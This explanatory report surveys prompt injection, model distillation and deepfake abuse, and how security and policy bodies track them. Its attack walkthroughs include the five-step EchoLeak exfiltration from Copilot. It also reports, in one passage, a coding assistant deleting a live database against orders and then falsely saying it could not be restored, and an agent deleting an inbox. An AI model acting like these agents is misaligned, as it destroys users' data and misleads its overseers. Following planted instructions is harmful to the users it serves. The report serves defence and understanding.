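# Tracking emerging AI risks: prompt injection, model theft, deepfake abuse and how policy adapts to them

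## What are these three threats, and what makes an AI threat new?

Prompt injection, model theft and deepfake abuse are three ways of attacking or misusing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that an AI system follows as an instruction when it should treat it only as content. Model theft means taking or copying an AI model without its developer's permission. Deepfake abuse means using AI-made images, video or sound to show real people saying or doing things they never said or did. All three have developed alongside AI systems, and security teams and lawmakers are still working out how to respond.

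### Models, agents and generators

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The model works in tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and at every step it predicts the next token from everything that came before. Nobody writes out the rules it follows. In training, software works through an enormous collection of text and adjusts a vast set of internal numbers, called the model weights, whenever the predictions are wrong. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone who has a copy can run it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which gives some idea of what the weights are worth.

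Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for exchanging data between programs. The customer's software sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never receives the weights.

A language model on its own only produces text, but an agent can also act because its developer has connected the model to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a browser agent that views pages, clicks and types "just as you would", and says that its usefulness makes it a more valuable target. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026)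 identifies this ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. When an agent goes wrong, it can take harmful actions such as sending an email, whereas a chatbot can only produce bad text.

Image and voice generators learn from pictures and recordings. A user supplies a description, a photograph or a sample of someone's speech, and the generator produces a new picture or recording to match. The results can fool people. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

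### The three threats

Suppose a user asks an email assistant whether anything in the inbox is urgent. One message looks like ordinary marketing but contains instructions telling the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant does so, and the user gets a summary that doesn't mention the deadline. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, built this scenario for a public contest in which people had permission to attack AI agents. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an OpenAI demonstration in which an agent working on an out-of-office reply read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the CEO. Such attacks work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no firm boundary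 between them.

Both examples are *indirect* prompt injection, in which the hostile text arrives in material that the model reads while working. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes direct from indirect injection by who the attacker is. In *direct* injection, the attacker is the user, who might be trying to override the instructions that a shop gave its customer-service chatbot. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read, and the user is often the victim. The victim may have no chance of noticing, because the planted text can be invisible to the human eye (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*,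 a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it, and the system does.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and the two overlap. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model past the limits its developer set, for instance to obtain instructions for building a weapon. Vassilev and colleagues class it as an attack by the system's main user, and the user can carry it out through direct injection. But the aims usually differ. A jailbreaker wants output that the model should refuse to give anyone, while the sender of the marketing email wants an email marked as read and has no right to ask for that. Because marking an email as read is an ordinary action, a filter that looks for dangerous content will not catch the request.

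Model theft can look just as ordinary. A rival can open accounts with a company that sells access to its model through an API, send questions in bulk and train its own model on the answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the terms of the company whose model supplies the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of the kind of prompt used, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Any customer might send that prompt, but according to the company, the sign of copying is tens of thousands of variations on one prompt arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

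A thief can also steal the weights themselves, by breaking in or with an insider's help. Definitions of "model extraction" vary. Broadly, it means learning a model's parameters or behaviour by sending it queries, and Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, uses it as another name for distillation attacks. NIST's narrower definition covers only details of a model's architecture and parameters. The difference between distillation and weight theft matters when assessing a loss, because a distilled model imitates the original with varying success, whereas someone who steals the weights has the original model.

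A plain example of deepfake abuse is a pupil who copies a classmate's school photograph, puts it through a nudification tool (software that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude or sexual image) and passes the result around. Bengio and colleagues write that schools have reported such cases and that the targets are mostly girls. Deepfakes have other criminal uses, including cloned voices that persuade an employee or a frightened parent to transfer money. Voice fraud works only if the listener believes the voice is real, but a fake nude harms the classmate even if everyone in the class knows it is fake.

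### Who suffers, and who can act

| Threat | Who suffers first | What the attacker needs | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | The system's own user | Control of something the model will read | The model's developer; the organisation that builds or runs the agent |
| Unauthorised distillation | The model's developer | Accounts that give access to the model | The developer; cloud platforms; governments |
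| Deepfake abuse | The person shown, or the person deceived | A photograph or voice sample, and a generator | Toolmakers; the platforms that carry the material; police and lawmakers |

The victims of these threats differ greatly in what they can do to protect themselves. A developer whose model a rival is copying has the logs, can close accounts and can complain to a government. The user of a hijacked assistant chose to use it and can decide how much of their mailbox it can access. The girl in the deepfaked school photograph may never have heard of the software, and she has no account or settings through which to limit what it does.

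Developers argue that model theft also harms the public. Anthropic says illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without them. That is plausible, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the copying. Its claim of public harm also depends on a prediction about what the copies will do, while the claim that theft harms the developer does not.

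### Vulnerabilities, incidents and threat classes

Three terms are easy to confuse. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. An incident is an event that caused harm or nearly did. A threat class is a group of attacks or misuses that work the same way and need the same kind of defence. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' email and can also send email has a vulnerability from the day it enters service. If a planted message makes it forward a client's file, that is an incident. If assistants from many makers fail in the same way for the same reason, the attacks on them form a threat class.

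The contestants whom Dziemian and colleagues recruited carried out 8,648 successful attacks. Counting these as incidents would be a mistake, because the inboxes, code repositories and websites were simulated. The attacks are good evidence of a vulnerability but no evidence of how often criminals use it.

Incident records also need careful reading, because they can present an accusation as fact. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, maintains a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that includes the entry *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary states as fact that the copying violates intellectual property rights, but the event was an accusation by US agencies, and the summary mentions no court ruling. Such an entry is a good reason to look into an event but a poor basis for deciding what the law is.

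### Three tests for a new class

Attackers come up with new tricks all the time, and most call for nothing beyond the usual repair. The word "new" is more useful if security and governance teams keep it for classes where the usual response fails. Three tests pick these out:

1. Recurrence. The attack or misuse turns up across unrelated products. If only one product suffers, its maker has a bug.
2. Patch. An ordinary software update does not remove the problem. Most security work assumes that someone finds a flaw, the maker ships a fix and the matter closes.
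3. Responsibility. Existing rules name no one who must prevent the harm or answer for it.

These are rules of thumb. Responsibility is the least reliable of them, because the answer varies by country and can change with a single vote.

Prompt injection passes all three. The evidence for recurrence comes from a contest in which Dziemian and colleagues tested 13 models from nine developers, and contestants successfully attacked every one. Attack success rates (successful attacks divided by attempts) ran from 0.5% to 8.5%. Contestants could read the preceding conversation before writing their text, which made attacks easier, so those rates are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. But that advantage does not explain why the same strategies worked on several families of models.

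To assess whether prompt injection can be patched, David C compares it with SQL injection, in which hostile text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by marking the input as data, which the database will then never execute. Language models offer no such marking, and David C thinks prompt injection may never have an equivalent cure. OpenAI agrees, though it has commercial reasons to be more optimistic. According to eWeek, the company trained an update of its browser agent against these attacks and still called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

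Casper and colleagues find that responsibility is spread over developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that no single actor can ensure an agent is secure. Security engineers have long known the underlying flaw as the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a program with special privileges into using them on the outsider's behalf. They can usually repair such a program, but David C argues that a language model is *inherently* confusable, so designers have to limit what it can do once someone has confused it.

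Model theft takes two forms. One is stealing weights or technical secrets, which is industrial espionage with a new target. Defences and law could build on what already existed, and no new threat class was needed. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets.

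Unauthorised distillation has a better claim to being a new threat. It recurs, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported campaigns against their models. In September 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory on the practice with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the advisory accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models since 2024. These accounts come from the affected companies and their government, but they concern more than one developer. A patch would not help much, because the copier uses the product as a customer does, and a developer cannot stop answering questions without going out of business. The claim is weaker on responsibility, because a customer who breaks the terms of service is at fault. But if that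 customer uses false accounts, the developer may not know who they are, and Anthropic says no company can solve the problem alone.

Deepfake abuse easily passes the recurrence test because it involves image, video and voice tools from many makers. It also passes the patch test because there is often nothing to patch. A nudification tool, for example, is designed to produce fake nudes. General image generators can have filters against sexual images of real people, but users can sometimes get around them or switch to a tool that has none.

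The crimes are mostly old. Fraud, blackmail, defamation and bullying all predate the software, and the laws against them still apply to people who use it. The gaps in the law depend on the place and the victim's age. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) found in August 2026 that a specific offence of creating sexual deepfakes of adults was still only a proposal there. England and Wales had already legislated against creating such images without consent, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. For children, Northern Ireland could rely on a 1978 order that covers fake indecent images as "pseudo-photographs". If the school in the example were in Belfast, a specific law would therefore have covered fake images of the classmate that summer, but not of her teacher.

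## How do security and governance teams find out about a new threat?

Security and governance teams may first hear of a new threat from a researcher presenting at a conference, a freelance hacker seeking a reward, an engineer reading a provider's logs or a journalist who has spoken to a victim. These people see different parts of the problem and report to different audiences, sometimes months apart. A team that follows only one channel can easily mistake a large amount of research on an attack for widespread criminal use, or take a lack of new database entries as a sign of safety.

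### Demonstrations, red teams and bounties

Much of the public knowledge about prompt injection comes from published demonstrations. A researcher attacks a real product, tells its maker, and later publishes the method and what it could extract. Polygraf AI's *Prompt Injection Attacks*, a guide from a company that sells defences, describes several examples. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could post text in a public Slack channel and use Slack's AI assistant to get another user's private data. PromptArmor told Slack on 14 August, and the finding became public that month. In January 2025, another security firm, Aim Security, found EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out the recipient's emails and files without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft did not fix the flaw until June.

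Researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the maker has a fix ready, which protects users when the flaw affects only one product. But many products share the weakness behind prompt injection, and for those five months other companies building email assistants could not learn from Microsoft's experience.

The difference between a demonstration and a crime tends to get lost as a finding is passed on. In its announcement *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, promises "real-world examples where attackers used prompt injections" to steal data. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* summarises the same report but introduces its examples as proof-of-concept scenarios. At least one of them was a real attack on a product, but someone who read only the announcement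 would take them all for crimes.

Red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, produces a fuller record because testers can log their failures as well as their successes. Dziemian and colleagues could therefore report attack success rates from their contest. Red teaming can also happen before a product's release, early enough to protect the first customers. But testers find only what they think to look for, and the company that hired them usually decides what to publish.

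In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. The finder privately reports the problem with the steps needed to reproduce it, and staff check the report before the company pays. HackerOne (2026), which runs such programmes for other organisations, based its latest annual report on 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in payments. The year before, HackerOne (2025) announced a 540% rise in prompt injection vulnerabilities reported on its platform.

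The public mostly sees these totals, not the reports behind them. A company can pay the finder, change its product and publish no advisory. Its customers then have no reason to search their own records for earlier use of the flaw, and a competitor with the same design never hears of it. This secrecy does limited damage with an ordinary bug, because the repair removes the danger, but a prompt injection report is often most useful to people who run other products.

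### What companies see in their own traffic

An AI company that runs its model on its own machines can examine every request and compare accounts. This is how Anthropic found the coordinated accounts described earlier, which no single conversation would have revealed. Detection can be quick, but the company chooses whether and when to tell anyone. It also cannot see how people use a model after they download its weights. When a customer has built an agent on the model, the company may see a strange instruction without knowing that it came from an outsider's email, or what harm the agent's next action did to the customer.

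Attackers who use several AI services leave part of the evidence with each provider. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the intruders used both Claude and ChatGPT to scout their targets and develop exploits. They exposed about 150 gigabytes of data. Anthropic and OpenAI could each see only the requests made to their own service.

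Information sharing between organisations is meant to fill such gaps. In the US, this usually happens through an information sharing and analysis centre, whose members exchange warnings and technical details in confidence. The Center for Internet Security runs one for state and local governments. Confidentiality makes members more candid, but outsiders don't receive the warnings, and membership can cost money. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) notes that the state and local centre began charging fees in June 2025. A small town that decides not to pay may also have no specialist of its own. AI developers have started to share signs of unauthorised distillation on a similar basis.

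Some companies have no choice about reporting. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) lists the legal deadlines:

| Law | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| DORA (EU, financial firms) | 4 hours, for major incidents |
| NIS2 (EU, essential and important services) | 24 hours, as an early warning |
| RAISE Act (New York, frontier AI models) | 72 hours |
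| SB 53 (California, frontier AI models) | 15 days |

These reports go to authorities, so other companies may not learn of the attack until much later, if at all. The deadlines also do not help with an attack the company hasn't noticed.

### Why the vulnerability registers miss prompt injection

Security teams in most industries rely on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public register of known flaws. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, runs it with federal money. When a researcher or a product's maker reports a flaw, an authorised body, often the maker itself, gives it a number, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, and publishes a short record of the product, the affected versions and the problem. The number lets a scanner, a news article and a repair notice all refer to the same flaw.

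The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a much shorter list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. To qualify, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy. Teams can use the list to decide what to repair first, and CISA can add flaws quickly. According to the timeline in ThreatCluster's *OrcaRouter AI Threat Report 2026 Highlights Rising Prompt Injection Risks*, a flaw in marimo, a programming notebook, received its public CVE record on 9 April 2026 and joined CISA's list on 23 April. Attackers had used the flaw to steal cloud credentials. EchoLeak's CVE record appeared on 11 June 2025, about five months after Aim Security found the flaw.

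Many AI flaws do get CVE numbers. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counted 6,086 vulnerabilities affecting AI systems among 330,239 CVE records, just under 2%. Makers and researchers disclosed 2,130 of them in 2025, up 34.6% on the year before, while CVE records as a whole grew by 17.9%. But a flaw in an AI product may be an ordinary programming mistake, so the total does not show how well CVE records cover attacks on the model itself.

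The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, publishes regular round-ups of AI exploits and incidents. The round-ups include both attacks and research findings, which OWASP gathers from online sources and from reports that people send in (OWASP, 2025). The round-up for the first quarter of 2026 covered 1 January to 11 April, and OWASP warned that it was not exhaustive. A summary on the website Claw Times lists eight major incidents from it and gives a CVE number for only one.

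That one concerned Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, in which a flaw let outsiders run their own code. It is the most conventional bug of the eight. The others were:

- the Mexican breach;
- an agent called OpenClaw that deleted the contents of a user's inbox;
- a data leak through an internal agent at Meta;
- an abuse of privileges on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems;
- a leak of source code from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, along with a campaign that used it to spread malware;
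- a breach that reached AI laboratories through their suppliers;
- GrafanaGhost, an indirect prompt injection against the AI features of Grafana, a monitoring product.

The rate of one in eight is low partly because several of these cases never belonged in the register. In Mexico, the AI tools did what their users asked, so there was no product flaw to assign a number to. The OpenClaw deletion resembles a 2025 case that Help Net Security describes, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database after receiving explicit orders to change nothing. It then invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. No attacker took part. The problem was the assistant's permissions, which an attacker could also have exploited through prompt injection.

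GrafanaGhost is closer to what the register is for, and it shows why prompt injection fits the register badly. A CVE record names a product and the versions at risk, but a company can change a model it hosts overnight, and its customers have no version number to check. It is also hard to define a single flaw. The register counts flaws separately if a maker can fix them independently, but in the contest the same strategies worked on models from several developers. One number for all language models would not help a repair team, and a separate number for each of the 8,648 successful attacks would help even less.

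Engineers can close the record of a SQL injection flaw once the database treats the input as data, but they may never reach that point with prompt injection. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes David C's warning that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated".

Companies can assign an identifying number to a particular route by which an attack does damage. In EchoLeak, according to Polygraf, the stolen data left inside a request for an image that Copilot made automatically. Microsoft could block that route and call EchoLeak fixed, even though the model would still confuse data with instructions. Sometimes a company has to redesign the product instead. After researchers used planted documents to get data out of Google's workplace assistant, a case known as GeminiJack, Google separated its search service from the assistant, according to Help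 Net Security. By contrast, replacing a bad release completely fixed the problem with Amazon Q, a coding assistant whose July 2025 update contained a prompt telling the agent to delete files and cloud data. Amazon shipped a patch and a security bulletin two days later.

CISA's list has the same gap, because an injection flaw without a CVE number cannot be added to it, however many criminals use the flaw. Organisations that repair only what is on the list will not learn about the flaw from it.

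### Incident databases

Incident databases record harms, so they can include cases that no vulnerability register would accept, such as a deleted inbox or a deepfake. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the best-known one, the AI Incident Database. Anyone can propose an entry, and editors group news reports about the same event under one number. The OECD's monitor is larger and uses software to collect news articles and sort them into events. It can pick up a story within days, but it can also make errors like the one described earlier, in which a summary stated an accusation as fact.

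Both databases depend heavily on the press. A cloned voice that costs a multinational company millions makes headlines, but a nudified photograph of a girl at one school may not, especially if her family wants privacy. If a hijacked assistant quietly forwards a file, the press won't report it unless somebody notices. The databases are therefore useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, but not for estimating how common each one is.

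MITRE tries to collect unpublished cases through its AI Incident Sharing scheme. Organisations submit reports in confidence, and MITRE shares anonymised versions with other participants. The reports can include technical detail that newspapers would leave out. Participation is voluntary, though, so a company with an embarrassing incident can choose not to take part.

Some indexes combine many of these sources. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has more than 7,000 entries, each labelled according to several threat catalogues, and its filters for severity and product make it convenient for finding similar cases. Its charts of incidents per year call for more caution, because an increase could mean more attacks, more reporting or more thorough curation.

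### How the shared catalogues change

A catalogue describes kinds of attack so that two teams can tell when they have similar problems. One such catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, is a matrix in which each column represents one of the attacker's aims, such as getting into a system or taking data out, and lists techniques for achieving it. Case studies connect the techniques to real attacks and research exercises. MITRE adds techniques as researchers and companies bring evidence of them, without waiting for a yearly edition, and gives each a permanent code.

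NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, is closer to a textbook than a warning service. This is the work by Vassilev and colleagues that supplied the distinction between direct and indirect injection. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The 2025 edition replaced one from January 2024. More than a year between editions is reasonable for settling definitions but much too long for warning teams about new threats.

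OWASP publishes a ranking, the Top 10 for LLM Applications ("LLM" stands for large language model). The third edition came out in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a software security company's guide to the changes, allows a comparison with the 2025 edition:

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | The model obeys text that it should treat as data |
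| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data leaks out through the system |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The system has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A component from outside is unsafe |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the model or the data behind it |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Excessive requests run up costs, block the service or help copy the model |
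| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A wrong answer leads to a wrong decision or action |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | A user extracts text that the developer meant to hide |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the store of documents that the model searches |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it |

The list covers model copying only as part of its entry on unbounded consumption, and it has no entry for deepfake abuse. It is meant for people who build applications on language models, so a school or a police force would need another source.

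The eighth entry shows how a revision works. In 2025 OWASP called it "system prompt leakage". A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before anyone uses it, and the worry was that users could talk the model into revealing it. By 2026 developers were giving models much more hidden text, including descriptions of the agent's tools and passages from company policies. OWASP widened the entry to cover all of this and renamed it. According to Invicti, the advice is to assume that users can discover anything in the hidden text and to keep secrets out of it.

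The entry also moved from seventh place to eighth, which can cause confusion because OWASP's codes combine the rank with the year. A company policy based on the 2025 edition uses "LLM07" to mean system prompt leakage, but the same code now means misinformation. OWASP has eased the problem with an appendix that maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The appendix also states which version of each framework it used.

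In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Invicti, the older list treats a model as one component of an application, while the newer one covers models that use tools, keep a memory and trigger further events. A company that uses an email agent therefore needs both lists.

Earlier editions of the main list relied on expert opinion. For 2026, the project also gathered 7,714 incident records, which, according to ReversingLabs, came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for the project's software to classify. The experts' vote carried three quarters of the weight and the records one quarter. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said the project was now testing expertise against real incidents (OWASP, 2026).

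Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident records alone. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the records.

OWASP says security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few clean cases reach a public database. Invicti takes the low count as a sign that defences are working. That may be true, but the count would also be low if victims failed to notice the attacks, if criminals had easier methods, or if the databases had no suitable place for the cases. The lack of a suitable place is certainly part of the reason, because vulnerability registers supplied many of the records.

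A weighted average of the two rankings would not have put prompt injection first. With three quarters of the weight on the vote and one quarter on the records, it would have scored 3.5 at best, because it ranked first in the vote and no higher than eleventh in the records. Sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti says the two rankings fully agreed, would have scored 2 and taken first place. So either OWASP used more detailed data than ranks, such as the number of votes, or its editors made an allowance for the missing cases. The top position is a defensible expert judgement about how much damage prompt injection could do, and people should not quote it as a measurement of the damage it has done.

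Other counts differ from OWASP's. Adversa AI, a security company, reported in 2025 that simple prompts had caused 35% of real AI security incidents. One of OWASP's eight cases for early 2026 was plainly a prompt injection. The two collections cover different periods and use different inclusion rules, and "simple prompts" could include jailbreaks too.

### Where does the 340% figure come from?

According to a widely repeated statistic, prompt injection rose by 340% in a year. Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, attributes the figure to the Center for Internet Security's 2026 report. In Kelly's version, it refers to "documented prompt injection attempts" and is based on "industry threat intelligence" from the last quarter of 2025.

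The percentage does not appear in the Center's announcement, its web page introducing the report, or Help Net Security's summary, though the summary includes other statistics. Even if Kelly's description is right, the Center only passed on a count by someone else, whom Kelly does not name.

AI Magicx's *Prompt Injection Attacks* cites a "2026 LLM Security Report" from OWASP and says that prompt injection is the fastest-growing category of cyberattack in the world. This claim is doubtful because the article makes basic errors about OWASP's work. It dates the new Top 10 to early 2026, but the list came out in August, and the ranking it prints is wrong from second place down. The actual 2026 edition found few cases and explains why.

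Other sources give the figure without the original attribution. Polygraf repeats it in almost the same words as Kelly and names no source. Astra Bastion's *State of AI Security 2026* lists a 340% increase in prompt injection attacks among the key findings of its analysis of more than 10,000 incidents, and ThreatCluster's summary attributes a 340% increase to research by OrcaRouter, another security vendor. Several independent studies could have arrived at exactly the same number, but copying is much more likely.

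Tracing the 340% figure therefore turns up neither of the two counts behind it nor a definition of what was counted. An increase of 340% means that the later number is 4.4 times the earlier one, which could be a rise from 10 to 44 or from 10,000 to 44,000. "Attempts" and "attacks" also differ, since a filter may block thousands of attempts without one of them succeeding. A security team should leave the figure out of its risk assessment.

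Better-documented statistics can mislead in some of the same ways. Check Point Research, part of a security company, reports that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. This is much more useful than the 340% figure because Check Point states what it detected and out of how many. But it observes only the prompts it can monitor, and a detector that improves or reaches new customers will find more even if attackers do nothing differently. Check Point also infers from the length of the prompts that indirect injection is growing, which may be true, but length is only a clue to where a text came from.

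Nearly all the organisations that publish such numbers also sell protection, so they have little reason to announce that attacks stayed flat. This affects which numbers reach the headlines, but it doesn't make the numbers false, and security companies often have the only data.

The number of exposed systems is the hardest thing to find. Attacks will rise when more organisations use AI, even if each system is as safe as before. According to Techzine's *Wiz*, the cloud security firm Wiz found managed AI services in 81% of the cloud environments it studied, up from 74% in early 2025. In a survey that Help Net Security cites, 82% of technology chiefs of US states and territories said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year before.

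HackerOne's figures can be roughly corrected for the growth in programmes that cover AI. Prompt injection reports rose by 540%, to 6.4 times their earlier level, while the use of these programmes rose by 270%, to 3.7 times. Reports per programme therefore rose by about 73%, which is still a large increase but much less alarming. The average programme may well cover more AI systems than before, in which case reports per system rose by less. Organisations may not be able to supply a better number. When OWASP released its list for agents, the list's co-lead Keren Katz said that companies were already facing attacks, "often without realizing that agents are running in their environments".

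## How does prompt injection work, and why has it not been fixed?

Nobody has a reliable count of prompt injection attacks, but there is little dispute about how they work. The weakness comes from the way software passes text to a language model. Developers have found ways to make it harder to exploit and to limit the damage, but no way to remove it from the model.

### One sequence of tokens

In the earlier example, a marketing message tricked an email assistant into hiding a deadline. The assistant's developer has written standing instructions and a list of tools, such as opening the inbox or marking a message as read. When the user asks whether anything is urgent, the assistant's software joins the developer's text and the user's question into one sequence of tokens and runs the model on it. The model outputs a request to open the inbox. The software opens it, adds the emails to the end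 of the sequence and runs the model again on the whole sequence. This time the model may output a summary or a request to use another tool.

If the model outputs a request to mark a message as read, the software carries it out. The request looks the same whether it came from the user's question or from a line in a stranger's email. Every token in the sequence can affect what the model produces next, and the request doesn't record which ones led to it.

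Markers in the model's input show where the developer's instructions, the user's message and the tool results begin. But the markers are tokens too, and they work only because the model has learned to respond to them. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), companies deliberately train models to trust developers and users more than tool results, and ordinary training conversations teach the same habit. An operating system checks whether a program has permission to open a file, however the request is worded. A language model's response depends heavily on wording, and text that imitates a trusted label can gain some of the label's influence.

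*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the name "prompt injection" to Simon Willison, an open-source developer who compared the attack with SQL injection in 2022. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form in 2023, using hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its rules.

### EchoLeak, from the email to the leak

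EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed a single planted message to set off a five-step attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's research. Each step relied on something that Copilot or the software around it had permission to do.

1. The attacker emailed an employee. Anyone can write to a company address, and the message contained no malware for a spam filter to catch. Microsoft also ran a classifier that looked for prompt injection, but the email read like a business request to a person, and the classifier let it through.
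2. The employee later asked Copilot about a work matter. Copilot could search everything the employee could read, including mail from strangers, and add relevant passages to its prompt. The hostile text now sat beside confidential files.
3. Copilot followed the planted instructions and put an image in its answer. The image's web address pointed to the attacker's server and had confidential text inside it. Copilot had permission to include links and images, and the filter that removed external links did not recognise every way of writing one.
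4. The employee's program tried to load the image as soon as it displayed the answer. It had permission to fetch pictures automatically, so nobody had to click.
5. A browser rule allowed images only from approved domains, which should have stopped the request. But one approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch outside addresses. The request went through Teams, and the confidential text arrived at the attacker's server.

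The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The email also included an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer gave no clue to where the instructions came from.

Reddy and Gujral date Microsoft's fix to May 2025, a month earlier than Polygraf does. EchoLeak was a working demonstration on a real product, but Microsoft said it had no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

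### Why the SQL repair does not carry over

The fix for SQL injection illustrates what David C thinks language models lack. The attack works when a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a database command. The fix, called a parameterised query, gives the database the command with a blank where the visitor's text will go. The database works out the command's structure before filling the blank, so the visitor's text can't become a command.

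A language model never reaches such a point. David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Narisetty and colleagues explain the same difficulty through grammar. SQL has strict rules that let a program tell a command from a value, but English does not. For example, "Please send the figures to Anna" is information if the user wants a summary of the email, and an instruction if the user has asked the assistant to deal with the email.

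Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection with two older flaws that let data act as commands: buffer overflows, where input spills into a program's control data, and cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text runs as code on a web page. They argue that engineers brought these flaws under control by restructuring software, after attempts to recognise hostile input failed. Such changes can spread slowly. David C notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them, and fears that prompt injection will follow the same course.

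The argument that the SQL comparison fails is convincing for the model itself, but the comparison remains useful for the ordinary software around the model. A tool request has a strict format, with the tool's name and perhaps a recipient or an amount, and a program can check these before the tool runs, however persuasive the hostile email was. David C also recommends safeguards of this sort.

### Training, marking and filtering

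Most early defences tried to make the model less likely to follow planted text. One way is to train it to rank instructions by their source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with a small model, GPT-5 Mini. OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's, then the user's, and tool results come last. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with those above it.

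Each training exercise set a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and added a lower-ranking message that conflicted with it. A second model wrote the conflicting message, tried it on the model being trained, and revised it if it failed. A short program then checked whether the response had followed the rule. After this training, the model's success rate against human attackers who adapted their methods rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Response quality fell modestly, with the model's share of wins against an older OpenAI model dropping from 71% to 66%.

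This is a large improvement, but nearly 12% of those human attacks still worked. The security researcher Johann Rehberger tested an earlier form of the ranking in 2024 and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary", as Willison reports in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*.

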